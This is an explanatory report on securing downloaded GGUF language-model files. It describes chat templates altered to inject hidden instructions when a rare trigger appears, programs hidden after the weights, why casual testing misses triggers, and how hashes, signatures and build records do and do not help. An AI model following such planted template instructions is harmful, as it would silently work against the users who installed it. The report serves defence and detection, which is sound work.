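GGUF Radar, the free tool that Düzgün released with the November findings, checks a model file without running the model. It looks for suspicious instructions in the template and for executable data hidden among or after the parts of the file that a runtime uses. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян*, it works on local files and Hugging Face repositories, so the firm could check a model before downloading it.

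The tool can also build a cleaned copy of a GGUF file. Düzgün describes four places in a file where someone can hide data. Attackers have used two of them, the template and the space after the weights, and Düzgün reproduced the other two in a laboratory. Cleaning covers all four and leaves the weights unchanged.

A cleaning tool would be useful for a file like Mir2k's, which contained a Windows program that no template comparison could reveal. The firm should therefore check the template and also scan the file for hidden data. It should then compare the cleaned copy's template with the provider's, because a tool can remove only what it recognises as malicious.

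Nobody has published a detection rate for GGUF Radar. It evidently detects the two November campaigns, but those are the cases its developer studied most closely. A fairer test would use altered templates from other researchers, mixed with many unusual but legitimate ones.

### Why trying the model out is not enough

The check many people would use, chatting with the model for a while, can expose a crude attack like Mir2k's, but it rarely exposes a template that activates only on a trigger. If a random test message contains the trigger with probability *p*, then *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

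| Trigger occurs in | Chance that 20 tests all miss it | 100 tests | 1,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 message in 100 | 81.8% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 message in 1,000 | 98.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 2,995 |
| 1 message in 10,000 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 29,956 |

If the trigger occurs in one message in 1,000, a hundred tests will miss it about nine times out of ten. If the firm then puts the model into use and its staff send 200 messages a day, they will send 4,000 over 20 working days. The chance that at least one of those contains the trigger is about 98%.

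The formula also assumes that the test messages resemble real ones, which tends to overstate the chance of finding a trigger. Fogel and colleagues describe choosing triggers that the intended victims use naturally but other people seldom do, so a tester with a different job may almost never type the phrase. For someone who only chatted with the model, *p* would be zero for the checkout-form trigger in their shopping test, and no number of tests would find it.

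Even a test that includes the trigger may reveal nothing, because the model may not follow the hidden instruction. If a test message contains the trigger with probability *p* and the model then follows the instruction with probability *q*, each test exposes it with probability at most *p* × *q*, since the tester also has to notice the effect. For a trigger that occurs in one message in 100, 300 tests have about a 5% chance of revealing nothing if the model always follows the instruction and the tester always notices. If the model follows it 19.2% of the time, as Qwen3-8B did in the AgentDojo tests, that chance rises to 56%.

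The firm can avoid the last two problems by comparing prompts instead of answers. In a sandbox, it can run the provider's template and the repackager's on thousands of its own past messages and check whether the finished prompts match. Any instruction that a message triggers will show up, whether or not the model would have followed it. An honest repair like Anna's would make every prompt differ, so the firm should first make the same repair in its copy of the provider's template. Formatting a message takes far less computing than answering it, so even 30,000 messages are manageable. The result still depends on *p*, and a trigger that appears in none of the past messages will stay hidden, but someone who reads the template can see the condition however rare the trigger is.

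## Signatures, hashes and records of origin

Reading a template takes time, and the firm has to do it again for every new file. Hashes and signatures can automate part of the work by confirming that a file or template is the same one somebody has already approved, but they can't confirm that it was safe to approve.

### What a hash covers

A hash is also called a checksum. SHA-256, a hash method commonly used for security, produces 64 letters and digits whether the input is a sentence or a five-gigabyte model. Changing one byte of the input gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash.

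A hash of the whole GGUF file detects any edit to the template, but only if the firm has a trustworthy hash to compare it with. A provider that publishes its own GGUF files can publish their hashes too. But when a repackager makes a new quantization, the provider has never seen the resulting file and has no hash for it. The repackager can publish a hash, which would expose changes made by anyone who copied the file later. It would not expose the repackager's own changes to the template, because the repackager would have hashed the file after making them.

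llama.cpp comes with a program for hashing GGUF files, but it ignores the template by design. llama.cpp's *llama-gguf-hash*, the program's documentation, offers users assurance that the weights are intact "even if metadata was updated". The source code, llama.cpp's *gguf-hash.cpp*, confirms this. The program goes through the tensors one by one and adds the data of each to the hash, but never adds the metadata.

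Suppose the firm uses this program to list the hashes of its original file, then adds the sentence about metric units to the template. If the edited file keeps its name, a check against the list still ends with "Success". The program can also derive a model identifier from the same data, and its documentation suggests using this identifier in databases. A clean model and a copy with a malicious template would get the same identifier.

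This is useful for the program's intended purpose, because a repackager who corrects a template can confirm that the weights did not change by accident. But a user may wrongly assume that "Success" covers the whole file.

The template can also be hashed on its own. *gguf tools*, a set of scripts for working with GGUF files, includes one that separately hashes the metadata, the weights and any individual field. The table shows which changes each kind of hash would detect.

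| What the program hashes | Altered weights | Altered template | Program hidden after the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The weights only, as llama.cpp's program does | Yes | No | No |
| The metadata only | No | Yes | No |
| The template only | No | Yes | No |

### What a signature proves

A hash on a web page is only as trustworthy as the page. A digital signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. The signer creates it with a private key, which nobody else should have, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

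*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes three kinds of claim that people can sign: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, or that it has some property, such as a test score. The signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but users still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

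Mir2k could have signed both of its malicious models. The signatures would have correctly passed every check, because the files came from Mir2k and nobody had altered them afterwards. A signature can also mislead if an attacker steals the key of someone users trust.

The Coalition claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model, but this is true only if users check the signature and know whose it should be. Signing also does little about repackagers, who have to change the file. Quantizing a model produces new files that the provider's signature does not cover, so the Coalition says that anyone who quantizes a model must sign the result. That signature proves the files came from the repackager, but the user still has to trust the repackager about the template.

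### Signing a model, step by step

The main standard is OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present it as a format for models of any type and size. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

1. **List the files.** The signing program computes a hash for each file in the model's folder and writes it next to the file's name.
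2. **Establish an identity.** The signer uses their own key or certificate, or logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. In the second case, a service called Sigstore issues a certificate that is valid only briefly and records the signing in a public log.
3. **Sign the list.** One signature covers the whole list. The program saves both in a small separate file and leaves the model files unchanged.
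4. **Verify.** The user tells the program whose signature to expect. The program checks the signature and the identity, computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.

The user has to get the signer's expected identity from a reliable source. If the user copies it from the page that offers the model, a fake page can supply the attacker's identity and the signature check will pass. Similarly, the public log lets people discover that someone has signed a model in their name only if they check it.

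OMS covers a template whether it is in a GGUF file or in its own text file. A separate text file has its own line in the list, but a template in a GGUF file shares a line with the weights, so a failed check does not show which of them changed. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the signing program, says the program can hash whole files or pieces of files, but no smaller parts.

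Hashing a GGUF file in pieces would not isolate an edit to the template either. Adding the sentence about metric units shifts the weights by 64 bytes, so almost every later piece would have a different hash even though the weights' values are the same.

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. To check a model, the user has to find the right version, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run the verification program. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as its example. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but not that the copy matches Meta's release. The version's label includes "tool-calling-fix", so the copy may well differ from Meta's.

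IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it publishes on Hugging Face. Users check the signatures against a particular IBM email address, and the check fails if anyone has added, removed or changed a file in the folder, including a template stored there. IBM still calls signing an experimental feature. Red Hat also has instructions for checking its own signatures on Granite models, so users need to know which company's signature they are looking for.

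Hugging Face did not sign the models people uploaded at the time of *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a discussion between ralphbean and other developers of the signing program. Fogel and colleagues write in 2026 that GGUF files circulate without signatures or records of how they were made. Signatures are mainly available for large companies' own releases, though there may be exceptions, but the firm wants a repackaged file.

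### Build records and bills of materials

A build record can show what a repackager did to a model, which the repackager's signature does not. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a standard for such records in ordinary software. A record for a GGUF file could list the provider's release and its revision, the llama.cpp version, the quantization level and the hash of the finished file.

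If the repackager edited the template after the conversion, the file would no longer match the hash in the record. An edit during the conversion should appear among the recorded steps. But a repackager who runs the conversion on a private computer can write a false record, so a record signed by an independent build service is better evidence. Sigstore describes a separate project that produces SLSA records for models built on GitHub or Google's cloud service.

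A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, according to ralphbean, it covers the components, training data, any earlier model it was based on, and other software it depends on. This description doesn't mention the chat template, and neither does the Coalition's list of the files in a model, which includes weights, configuration files, tokenizers and training logs.

A bill of materials that listed every file would include a template stored as a text file. It would list a GGUF file as a single item and would not show that the file contains a program. Somebody could add the template's hash as an extra entry. OMS also reserves a section for such information, but Maruseac and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that support for it was still to come.

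ralphbean's proposal shows how all these records might work together. The provider signs the model and adds a build record and a bill of materials, and Hugging Face signs the files it receives. A company's security team checks the records and adds its own signature, and a quality team adds its test results. The company's server loads the model only if it finds the signatures of both teams.

Each new record adds a file to the folder, which could break a signature that covers everything there, so ralphbean (2025) submitted a change to the signing program that leaves such records out of the list of files to sign by default. The proposal has a larger gap for users of GGUF files, because it follows a model that everyone copies unchanged and includes no step in which a third party quantizes the weights.

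### Verifying a template after quantization

Quantization doesn't require changing the template, so the provider's signature on it could remain useful even when the rest of the file is new. For example, a provider might release a model with a 2,500-byte template in a text file and sign that file separately. A repackager might then quantize the weights and copy the template unchanged into a GGUF file.

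The firm downloads the GGUF file. Its hash does not match any that the provider has published, and the provider's signature on the full release does not cover it. But the firm extracts the template's 2,500 bytes, saves them under the original file name and checks them against the template's own signature. The check passes, so the firm knows the template is identical to the provider's.

If the repackager had added the sentence about metric units, the firm would have extracted 2,560 bytes with a different hash, and the check would have failed. It would also have failed if the conversion software had dropped a line break at the end of the text. The provider should therefore sign the text exactly as it will appear in a GGUF file.

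If a provider signs the template separately, an attacker could put an outdated template, or one the provider wrote for a different model, in the file with its valid signature. The Coalition for Secure AI warns of "integrity drift" when people sign the parts of a model separately, and recommends one signature over a list of all the files. A provider that signed the template separately would need to sign the model's name and version along with it, and users would still have to find out which version was current.

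The Coalition's preferred method can also solve the problem of quantization. Since the signed list has a separate hash for each file, the firm can verify the signature on the list and then check only the template's hash against it. The provider would not need to sign anything extra if it kept the template in a separate text file. The Coalition describes such partial checks for people who download only some of a model's files. Neither the Coalition nor the instructions from NVIDIA and IBM discuss templates extracted from GGUF files.

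| Part of the process | Status |
|---|---|
| Signed list of the files in a provider's release | In use at NVIDIA and IBM |
| Program that extracts a template from a GGUF file | Available |
| Program that hashes one metadata field | Available |
| Separate signature on a template | Possible with existing programs, but not a documented practice at NVIDIA or IBM |
| Signed record of a conversion to GGUF | Possible in principle, but not normal practice among repackagers |
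| Runtime that accepts only templates on an approved list | Proposed by Fogel in 2025 |

Even with every part in place, the firm would learn nothing about the quantized weights, which could contain a backdoor. An honest repair like Anna's would also fail the check, because her template differs from the provider's. Anna could sign her version in her own name, and the firm could compare it with the provider's and decide whether to accept it.

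### The dispute over responsibility

The companies involved have disagreed about who should do this checking. When Pillar Security reported its findings in June 2025, Hugging Face did not consider them a vulnerability, and LM Studio left users to vet models. Fogel adds that Hugging Face asked for more information, answered a week after the first report, and said it would take the matter into account in future designs.

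Fogel concludes that both companies placed these attacks outside their responsibility. This fairly describes LM Studio's answer. Hugging Face, at least in Fogel's summary, gave a narrower answer about how its site displays templates and did not assign the job of checking them to anyone. Fogel paraphrases both companies, so their exact words might give a different impression. Neither company had promised a fix when Fogel and colleagues finished their 2026 paper.

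The platforms have good reasons to be cautious. A hub that blocked every unfamiliar template would block many legitimate repairs and customisations. LM Studio is in an even weaker position because its users download models that other people made and another company hosts. Fogel and colleagues partly accept this argument. They oppose restricting what templates can do and would rather control who writes them and record where they came from.

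Users could hardly review a template that LM Studio loaded without a warning or that Hugging Face's page left out. The need to allow customisation is a good reason not to ban unusual templates, but it does not justify hiding them. A platform that expects users to check templates should at least show them the right one, which would not require it to decide which templates are malicious.

### What each party could do

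Providers could sign their releases and keep templates in separate text files with little effort. They could also publish their own quantized models so that users wouldn't need a repackager for them. IBM did this with llama.cpp for four sizes of its older Granite code models. But the provider would have to make and store several versions of each model and update all of them whenever the template changed. Official quantized models also wouldn't help people who want an uncensored model.

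Repackagers could sign their files with an account they already have. Signing one file takes little work, but every correction to a template would require a new signature, and the signing program has to read the whole file to compute its hash. A repackager who can now replace the first part of a file on Hugging Face in a few minutes would need a complete copy to sign it.

A hub could sign models for repackagers. Google tested this with Kaggle, its site for sharing data and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) explains that users uploaded models as usual while the site signed each one in the background with the uploader's identity. The site then checked the signature and displayed a "signed" status. This takes almost no effort from repackagers, but the hub has to run an identity service and control who may sign for an organisation.

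With signed models, users would still have to check the signer's name, although OpenSSF says they would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or an impostor. The fake Privacy Filter would have had a valid signature from "Open-OSS", and a "signed" label might have reassured someone who overlooked the difference between that name and "openai". A label would be more useful if it showed the signer's name and whether the template matched the original model's.

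Hugging Face could produce the second part of that label without signatures by comparing the hash of the template in each GGUF file with the hash of the one in the original repository. Computing the hashes would take little compute. The comparison would be difficult for the many repositories that name no original, or name one that no longer exists. Hugging Face would also have to deal with complaints from repackagers whose honest repairs it had marked as different.

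Runtimes could show the template before a model's first use and warn the user if it was unfamiliar. Ollama already compares templates with a list of known ones, though it runs those it does not recognise. Users would learn to ignore warnings that appeared too often, and warning about every difference would have flagged about one in seven of the repositories compared in the ggufdoctor survey. A company could be stricter on its own servers, where it can approve a few templates and refuse all others.

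Without waiting for any of this, the firm can quantize the provider's release itself, either on its own computer or through the Hugging Face page that the llama.cpp project recommends. Using its own computer requires a much larger download, and with either method someone has to repeat the work when the provider updates the model. In return, the template comes straight from the provider, so no repackager has had a chance to change it.
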